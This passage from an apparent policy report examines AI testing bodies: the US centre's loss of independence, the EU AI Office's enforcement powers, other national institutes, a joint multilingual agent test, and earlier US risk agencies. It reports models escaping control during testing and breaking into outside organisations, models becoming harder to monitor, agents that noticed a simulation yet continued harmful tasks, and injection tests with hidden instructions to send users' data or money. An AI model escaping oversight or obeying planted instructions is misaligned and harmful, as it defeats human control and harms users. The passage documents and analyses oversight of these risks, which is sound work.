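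The events of June partly support that argument. CAISI had tested the model in question and was widely agreed to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, yet people without comparable knowledge made the decision. Testers who report to the president's advisers are more likely to be heard before the next such decision, and some observers told the AP that the centre might also get more money. There is a partial precedent in Britain, where Jade Leung was an executive at the country's institute and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the same time.

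However, the same advisers could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed the president or a friendly company. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public interest. The worry has a specific basis, because Cairncross reportedly helped stop the centre's reports in June, and his office made the September request to keep new models from the British institute. He had also clashed with Bessent, whose department helps run the classified tests, so the centre could end up on one side of a dispute between its most important users.

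The British precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the UK institute combines its access to ministers with public reports on named models. Its warning to the prime minister in November was published, so an adviser who ignored it would have had to do so publicly. CAISSI now gives its findings on American models only to the government and the developers.

Much of the industry would prefer a stronger centre. OpenAI called for one in early June, and KEYT reported in late August that many companies saw CAISI as their natural contact in government because of its expertise and existing agreements. Companies may value competent testers, and they may also prefer CAISI because it cannot stop a release, as another bureau had just done.

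The evidence for mission drift is mixed. The centre's known work in 2026 still concerned severe risks, particularly cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and its access to unreleased models grew. But none of the three publications after June reported tests for loss of control, although the year's worst incidents were of that kind. The centre may be running such tests in secret.

The centre's independence has suffered more clearly. Within seven months the White House had removed a director, reportedly halted reports and drawn senior staff into its own chain of command. It could do this without asking Congress, which had not passed bills to establish the centre in law. There is no public evidence yet that anyone has altered a finding, or that the new arrangement has led officials to act on one. If the centre could publish at least summaries of its tests on American models, Congress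 could see whether the president's advisers had taken the findings into account, which would answer much of the objection to the centre's closeness to them.

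## The EU AI Office: a legal mandate over systemic risk

The British and American institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and neither can make the developer act on the results. The European Union put both powers into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that offer the most capable models in Europe. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those duties. Companies have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Office has been able to investigate and fine them since 2 August 2026.

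### Which models the law covers

The Act uses "high-risk" for AI systems in sensitive settings, such as hiring or medical devices. "Systemic risk" is a separate category that concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which companies build into products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Article 3(65) of the Act (full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) defines a systemic risk as one specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. A model that helps somebody start a pandemic or escapes human control would qualify, but so might one that discriminates against millions of people.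 The Office could therefore focus entirely on systemic risk and still do little about catastrophic risk.

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the level at which Biden's order would have required American companies to report. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

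Computing power is a convenient test because a company can estimate it before training ends. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria it considers, such as the model's size and training data.

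### What developers must do

Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, gives the developers of systemic-risk models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the tests.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
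4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The developer does all this itself and can release the model once it has made its own assessment. No government body has to test or approve the model first.

The duties are short and general, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they meet the same legal duties in some other adequate way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promised signatories a "clear, collaborative route to compliance", as ASIS International reported.

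The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A company that signs must describe in advance how it will look for risks, test for them and decide how much risk is acceptable. If a model fails the company's own criteria, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also send the Office a report on each model. Every signatory has to examine four risks:

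- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control.

This list is similar to the British institute's agenda and much broader than Trump's June 2026 order on cyber capability. It also protects the work on loss of control better than a British minister's speech could, because the Commission could not drop the subject without revising a published document that companies have already signed.

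The Code's main weakness is that each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk and does most of the testing. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, similarly argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They said the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Code partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluations in many cases, and the European Commission has been consulting experts on what qualifications the evaluators need.

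The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most relevant developers have signed, but does not name them.

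### If a company refuses to share its tests

Suppose a company trains a model with three times the threshold amount of computing, releases it in Europe and declines to show anyone its test results. The table compares how the AI Office and an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation, such as the British one, could respond.

| Stage | AI Office | Voluntary institute |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Hold a compliance dialogue | Ask the company to cooperate |
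| Documents | Demand the test results (Article 91) | Read what the company has published |
| Testing | Demand access to the model (Article 92) | Test the version available to the public |
| Changes | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Recommend safeguards and warn ministers |
| Penalty | Fine the company (Article 101) | None |

The Office would probably start by talking to the company, because the Commission calls dialogue its "first tool of choice". If that failed, the company would be in a weak legal position, because Article 53 requires it to keep documentation, including its evaluation results, and to give it to the Office on request. A company that ignored the request or sent misleading answers could be fined for that alone.

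If the documents were not enough, the Office could test the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It could also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first showing that the documents were inadequate, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

The procedural rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, let officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what they test. The Office can demand a version of the model without safeguards, which the British institute has to negotiate for.

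The Commission may hire outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the tests from conflicts of interest, but it may disadvantage some of the most experienced evaluators, who often work for AI developers.

If the tests then showed that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, Article 93 would let the Commission require the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. In an urgent case, the Commission could keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it had initial evidence that the company had broken the law, no matter how dangerous the model was.

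Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A well-funded developer might accept that as a cost of business and would probably worry more about losing its European customers.

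Even these powers have gaps. If the company had let people download the model, a recall would not remove the copies they already had. A developer can also avoid the Act by not offering its model in Europe, but an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against Europeans.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to simplify the Act. This was the strongest test so far of whether the law can withstand pressure. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Office gained its powers over general-purpose models.

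The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

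The amendments do not change the systemic-risk rules in Articles 51 to 55, which define the models and the developers' duties, or the enforcement rules in Articles 88 to 94 and 101. The web guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore reasonably calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary. The most closely related change is to Article 56. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, and now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. Developers can still use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

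The Omnibus also put the Office in charge of supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI features inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these products, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It may also run a sandbox, where companies try out new products under supervision. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the Office enforces those bans for the products it supervises.

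These harms are serious, but like the British institute's work on crime, they could draw attention away from catastrophic risks if the same officials handle both, even though the law on catastrophic risks has not changed. Complaints about abusive images will come with identifiable victims and public anger, while a possible loss of control over an unreleased model may produce neither. Lawmakers tried to prevent such a shift by requiring "adequate resources" for the Office, but they made this subject to the normal budget process, so it guarantees no particular sum.

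### About 40 people for the most capable models

Before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36. The two sources may have counted on different dates or defined the unit differently.

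On either figure, the Office has less than half as many people for this work as the British institute has technical staff, and they must enforce the law as well as understand the models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present number. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it has reason to recommend a high number, but the comparison with Britain supports its view that the Office needs more staff.

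The Office can draw on outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department that includes the Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The scientific panel can raise alerts. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers might be especially useful to a small team, because an employee can say which tests a company left out of its report.

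It is still unknown whether the Office can test frontier models well. Access to a model's weights is of little use if its staff cannot design the right experiments, and the Office has published no results comparable to the British institute's tests of named models.

### From letters to a possible investigation

In March 2026, after the companies' duties had begun, an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including in a compulsory summary of their training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office could not punish them at the time.

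The July incidents came just before it could. OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, urged the Office to be more active and complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a "company blog post". If he was right, OpenAI either did not think it had to report the incident or reported it too late for the Office to learn of it before the blog post.

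On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

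By October the Office had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Office had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies to be insufficient, and had asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

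By 6 December the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not announced any model tests, orders to change a model, or fines.

An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers disagree about this, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exclusion also would not apply to Sol, OpenAI's flagship and one of its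 two models involved, if the company was already offering it in Europe.

This dispute matters more for loss of control than for misuse, because criminals usually need a released model, while a model can escape during testing before release. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, the Office would have little power at the stage when such behaviour may first appear.

### How far the law prevents drift

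The Office is also supposed to help European companies develop and use AI. At a meeting of the Act's advisory forum in November, officials reported on both enforcement and innovation. Two days later, the AI Board heard from the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and discussed how to help small companies expand their use of European AI. Virkkunen is responsible for both the Act and Europe's technological independence, so she faces much the same conflict of interest as British ministers.

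The law gives the Office little independence from the Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* quotes the Act's definition of the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The Commission could reorganise the staff or move them to other work, but cancelling the companies' duties would take a vote by the Parliament and the member states. The Omnibus passed in about eight months, though, so that protection also depends on continued political support.

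The Office could also drift less visibly, without any amendment to the Act. Under Article 92, it "may" conduct evaluations, so it could keep its powers and choose not to use them. It could continue the dialogue with a company indefinitely, and the company's rivals would see that refusal has no consequences.

American pressure could encourage this, though there is little public evidence that it has. Since 2025 the US centre has had instructions to oppose "burdensome" foreign rules. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU failed to persuade Trump to support a global agreement on AI and renewed its efforts after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. A conflict of laws is a more concrete danger. If the US government repeated June's ban on foreigners using Anthropic's models while the Office was demanding access, the company might have to break either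 American or European law.

The Office has not so far moved away from severe risks. Its most prominent inquiry concerns agents that acted outside their developers' control, and it asked three rounds of questions in about three months. On the five questions, it has a stronger legal right of access than either institute, and companies must follow its orders. Its mandate is broad but written into law. In practice, its work on systemic risk consists mostly of dialogue and letters.

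The AI Office does worst on publication. The Commission did not name the companies that received its August requests, and the documents they send are confidential under the Act. The Omnibus requires the Office to publish its binding decisions on AI products, but not its decisions on the underlying models. If the Commission decides not to investigate OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders may never learn whether it backed down or the companies' answers were good.

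## Institutes in other countries and their renamed international network

Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, but the institutes in South Korea, Singapore and Canada still used the word in mid-2026, and Australia had chosen it for a new body. The table compares seven national institutes, all created by government decision rather than by statute.

| Country | Announced or opened | Host | Stated purpose | Since then |
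|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Methods and standards for evaluating AI safety | More specialists and computing power |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Closing gaps in the science of AI safety | More work on AI agents |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Same name in July 2026 |
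| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Research on misuse and loss of control, and help for companies | Legal basis since January 2026 |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics ministry | Safe AI suited to Indian conditions | Outside the international network in July 2026 |
| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | National security risks, support for regulation, reliability of models | Same name in July 2026 |
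| Australia | November 2025 | Industry department | Testing new AI capabilities and sharing information on risks | Too new to judge |

France's institute, INESIA, has always had *sécurité* in its name, a French word that can mean safety or security. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) translates it as "security". The French government announced the institute ten days before the Paris summit of February 2025, so JD Vance's remarks there did not prompt its interest in national security.

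Australia is the better test of whether governments lost interest in safety after the Paris summit, because its institute has a safety mission. Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute nine months after the summit, with a purpose similar to the British institute's original one. Australian specialists had already contributed to a joint test of AI agents that several countries published in July 2025. The institute can warn about a model, but nobody is required to act on the warning. A week after announcing the institute, the government published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws and set aside the mandatory guardrails ministers had proposed earlier.

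### South Korea's institute and its industrial policy

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 to study risks such as "abuse and loss of control", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Its first head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that could hold back their global competitiveness, and would not act as a regulator. He had already talked to European officials about how companies that followed Korean law might get exemptions from European rules.

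In 2025, a year and a half after its founding, the American centre received instructions to serve industry and resist foreign rules. The Korean institute had a commercial purpose from the start, so its support for companies does not show that its purpose has changed, though that support may still be a conflict of interest.

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose clause combines the protection of human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Article 12 is devoted to the institute, according to the contents list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). The chapter on technology and industry has 17 articles, three of them inserted later, and the chapter on ethics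 and trustworthiness has ten. The Assembly's first amendment, in December 2025, was largely meant to give a legal basis to initiatives announced after the Act, including a national AI research institute, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025).

In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Lee (2026) writes that the Act directs the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" a safety institute. This makes it harder for a minister to abolish the institute, though the word "designate" may let the minister give the job to another organisation.

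The Act also places safety duties on developers of "high-performance" AI, which a draft decree defined as systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in Biden's order. But the largest fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer, and the government has promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

The government's priorities are clearer in its budget. The science ministry plans to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and 27.4 billion won (roughly $20 million) on safety and trust, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. The safety and trust budget also has to pay for work on deepfakes and ethics.

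This ratio exaggerates the neglect, because graphics processors cost far more than researchers, and one processor project accounts for 3.85 trillion won of the larger figure. The safety budget is also due to grow by 36%. A better measure is the number of people who can test a model. The Korean institute had six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). A member of the governing Democratic Party raised the shortage in parliament's science committee, according to 김's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026). Six people could run automated question sets, but they could not do much of the expert red-teaming that the British institute does.

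The Korean institute may soon also have the delicate job of testing a model in which the state owns a share. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won in equity in a project to build a Korean frontier model from 2027, including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia processors. British ministers, by contrast, only sought Anthropic's help and investment.

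South Korea, however, is moving in the opposite direction from the United States on publishing test results. In June 2026, the same month as the reported halt in Washington, the Korean institute decided to start releasing its test results, which it had kept private since its founding. 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* that the release would be gradual and would cover Korean and foreign models. This would let outsiders see whether the institute treats Korean developers more gently than others.

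### How the network lost the word "safety"

The institutes also have a joint organisation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments signed a statement of intent at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

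The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) committed the members to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to "suggest solutions". They planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The drafters softened all four commitments with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

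A year later, in early December 2025, the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, first reported the change, citing a draft document that described a "re-focus". The UK government announced it officially on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which named Britain as the network's coordinator.

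The announcement attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and does not name a member that asked for it. The United States is the most obvious candidate, given Lutnick's changes to its own institute, but that is a guess. A neutral title may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued American membership among the administration's policies on AI risk. Britain also had little reason to object, since it had dropped the word "safety" first and gained the coordinator's role.

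The network's aims changed more than its soft wording in 2024 might suggest. The founders wanted to understand risks and propose remedies. The 2025 announcement refers to "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI" and to public trust that will help people adopt the technology, but no longer lists reducing harm as an aim. The American hosts had already promised to support "trustworthy AI innovation" at the launch, in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*.

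### A joint test of AI agents

Before it changed its name, the network ran its first two joint tests in San Francisco and Paris, and published its third and largest in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Nine of the ten members took part in the third test, all except the United States, which had been the network's first chair.

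*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages to two unnamed models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B). The tools were simulated so that a mistake could not hurt anyone.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, which tested hijacking, the agent had to read a file for an innocent task, and the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. Still others were ordinary chores with a less obvious risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. People marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other models graded the same attempts for comparison.

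| | Average | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, tasks passed | 46% | 33–57% |
| Model B, tasks passed | 23% | 14–35% |
| First grading model, disagreement with people | 23% | 15–36% |
| Second grading model, disagreement with people | 28% | 23–41% |

In the network's previous test, which used ordinary conversation, the best scores reached about 99%. The drop suggests that a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still carry out a dangerous task, but the two tests used different models and tasks.

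The pass rates also mix safety with competence. An agent failed if it helped a fraudster, refused an innocent request or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks went wrong in execution. Model A's 46% pass rate therefore does not mean that it did harm in the other 54%. The French team concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is "extremely difficult to interpret".

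The Canadian team's tests in Farsi show how a safety score alone can mislead. Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because its Farsi was too poor to carry them out. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The disagreement between people and grading models also matters for the British institute's automated tests, which rely on models as graders too. The grading models were usually too lenient. In one case a model detected that the agent had begun a malicious task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

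Britain led the cyber part, testing two open models on standard hacking challenges with Australia and the EU AI Office. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the British institute's later work on token limits supported their warning. The test computers had faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may have been too low.

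The exercise provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. It had no tests for biological weapons and none designed for loss of control, although a few agents said they were in a simulation and carried on with the harmful task. The organisers said they cared more about methods than results, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this. They learned a good deal about methods, mostly from mistakes they made while testing in nine languages.

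### Common methods without a common purpose

The renamed network worked mainly on guidance in 2026. In February it published the principles its members had agreed on, which NIST also announced. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. Under these principles, evaluators should state what a test is for, report their uncertainty, check the records of what a model did, and let others repeat the work. In July the members met again in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which is for outside evaluators and draws partly on American guidance.

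Three institutes published their own papers alongside it. Singapore's covered testing whole AI systems, not just the models inside them. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on a test. France's advised testers with little time or money to ask first what decision their work would inform and what result would change it.

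The network's members can work together on measurement without sharing the same goals. An American official who hopes to show that a Chinese model is inferior and a European official who is considering a recall both need scores with reliable error margins. The guidance may be even more useful to the smaller institutes, since six Korean evaluators cannot develop every method themselves. The network has continued this shared work under its new name, and the United States still takes part.

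The members' differences reappear when they have to choose what to measure. In February they left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the ability being tested could lead to harm. Some participants pointed out that a score on a public benchmark does not always measure a risk. But without a risk model, a tester can report that an AI model solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges but not whether a hospital should worry, so the network could measure abilities accurately without warning anyone of the danger.

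Institutes would also answer the French question about decisions differently. The EU AI Office might use a bad result to order a model off the market, while the US centre might see the same result as something foreign regulators could use against US companies. The Korean institute would have to consider the effect on Korean companies.

Members with closer ties have also tested in pairs. Britain and the United States jointly examined Kimi K3's cyber abilities in July 2026. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a joint test with South Korea's institute of whether agents leak data during routine office and customer-service work. Two institutes can agree on a purpose more easily than ten, and they need to trust fewer people with sensitive findings.

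Even two institutes that work closely together depend on access to the models. In September 2026, the White House delayed testing by Britain, the network's coordinator. The United States was also a member of the network, but no agreement on methods gave Britain a way to object.

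## Earlier risk agencies that governments abolished, emptied or split

The first AI safety institutes are three years old, too young to show what usually happens to small public bodies that warn of danger. Older American agencies did comparable work on other risks, and politicians have since closed, emptied or split them, or tried to close them.

| Body | Legal basis | What politicians did | Position in late 2026 |
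|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Act of 1972 | Congress stopped funding it in 1995 | Closed |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Acts of 1946 and 1954 | Congress split it in 1974 | Two successor agencies |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | Act of 2022 | The White House let it empty by mid-2025 | One publicly known official, who took another job on 30 November |
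| Chemical Safety Board | Act of 1990 | President Trump repeatedly asked Congress to stop funding it | Congress refused for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give its members early notice of the benefits and harms new technologies might bring. Until then, they had relied on the executive branch for expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if a programme went ahead. British officials made much the same complaint 60 years later about AI companies assessing their own work.

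The founders tried hard to keep the office out of party politics. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its reports set out Congress's options without recommending one. The board chose the director and could subpoena witnesses and documents. Executive agencies had to give the office information on request.

Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985, though contractors brought the total to around 200 by the end. It produced about 750 publications in 23 years.

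Critics found the reports slow and sometimes biased, and said that other bodies could do the work. Complaints of duplication went back to at least 1979, when Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of the office's budget, told a hearing that he heard from time to time that the office very often duplicated other congressional agencies' studies. The complaint put the office at risk only after Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and looked for savings. The House did not appoint its members of the office's board.

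Some Republicans fought to save the office. Houghton, the Republican chairman of its board, worked with members of both parties on amendments to preserve its funding, and then paid tribute to it in *In Memoriam* (1995). Their effort failed, and Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office, whose funding ended in February 1996. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the savings from closing it "largely symbolic".

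Congress never repealed the 1972 act because it didn't need to. An agency must get a new appropriation every year, so lawmakers can end it by leaving out one line, without making a separate decision to change the law.

One explanation for the closure is that the office's neutrality left it without allies. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* argues that an objective information service was hard to defend against the claim that the Congressional Research Service could do its work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a paper on the office's history, adds that the office's responses to early criticism limited how it could answer the same criticism later.

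Neutrality can't fully explain why Congress closed the OTA, because Congress kept the Research Service, which is also neutral. The Research Service answers questions from any member, whereas the OTA did studies for committee chairs, its own board or its director, so most members could vote to close it without losing anything they used. Critics had complained that the OTA served a narrow constituency.

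Congress slowly revived this work from 2002, when it began paying its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to do some technology assessment. The GAO had completed 16 assessments by 2019, compared with 750 publications from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA's total includes background papers and workshop proceedings, so the gap in output is smaller than these numbers imply, but it is still large. AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007) describes the GAO's planned budget for these studies as far lower than the OTA's.

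In 2019, more than 20 years after the OTA closed, the audit agency set up a science and technology team. It planned to expand the team from 49 analysts to 140, almost exactly the OTA's old staff cap. The House also voted that year to spend $6 million on reviving the OTA, but the final budget left the money out.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was much larger and more powerful than the other three bodies, with national laboratories and responsibility for making the country's nuclear weapons. Its weakness was a conflict of interest that Congress had written into its mandate.

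Congress established the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 act opened the way to commercial nuclear power and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the regulation, the AEC tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that it would hold back the industry's growth. The AEC's programmes soon drew criticism.

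The commission first tried to solve the problem internally. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff from the general manager's office to a new line of command under a director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. Inspectors no longer worked for the manager whose projects they might delay. But the commissioners were still responsible for both safety and growth, and they would have to settle any serious conflict between the two.

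Congress went further with the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating civilian nuclear power, while a new research agency took over weapons, research and the promotion of nuclear energy. Both successors began work on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

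Worries about safety were only part of the reason for the split. Congress also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research together, which the 1973 oil embargo had made urgent. Lawmakers who cared little about reactor inspections therefore had their own reason to vote for the bill. The conflict of interest had existed for 20 years when Congress removed it, at a time when another problem called for the same reorganisation.

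*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts how both successor agencies survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight of the industry credible. The NRC has an interest in saying so, but its basic point holds, because a regulator that no longer has to promote an industry has one less reason to excuse the industry's faults.

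Congress revisited the NRC's purpose after the separation. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* records that Congress amended the commission's powers again in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, partly to strengthen its workforce. The act also required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Howard Lutnick gave the US AI centre a similar message in 2025, when he promised to free innovators from limits. In the nuclear case, Congress made the change through an ordinary law, and the regulator kept its power to refuse a licence.

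### The White House pandemic office

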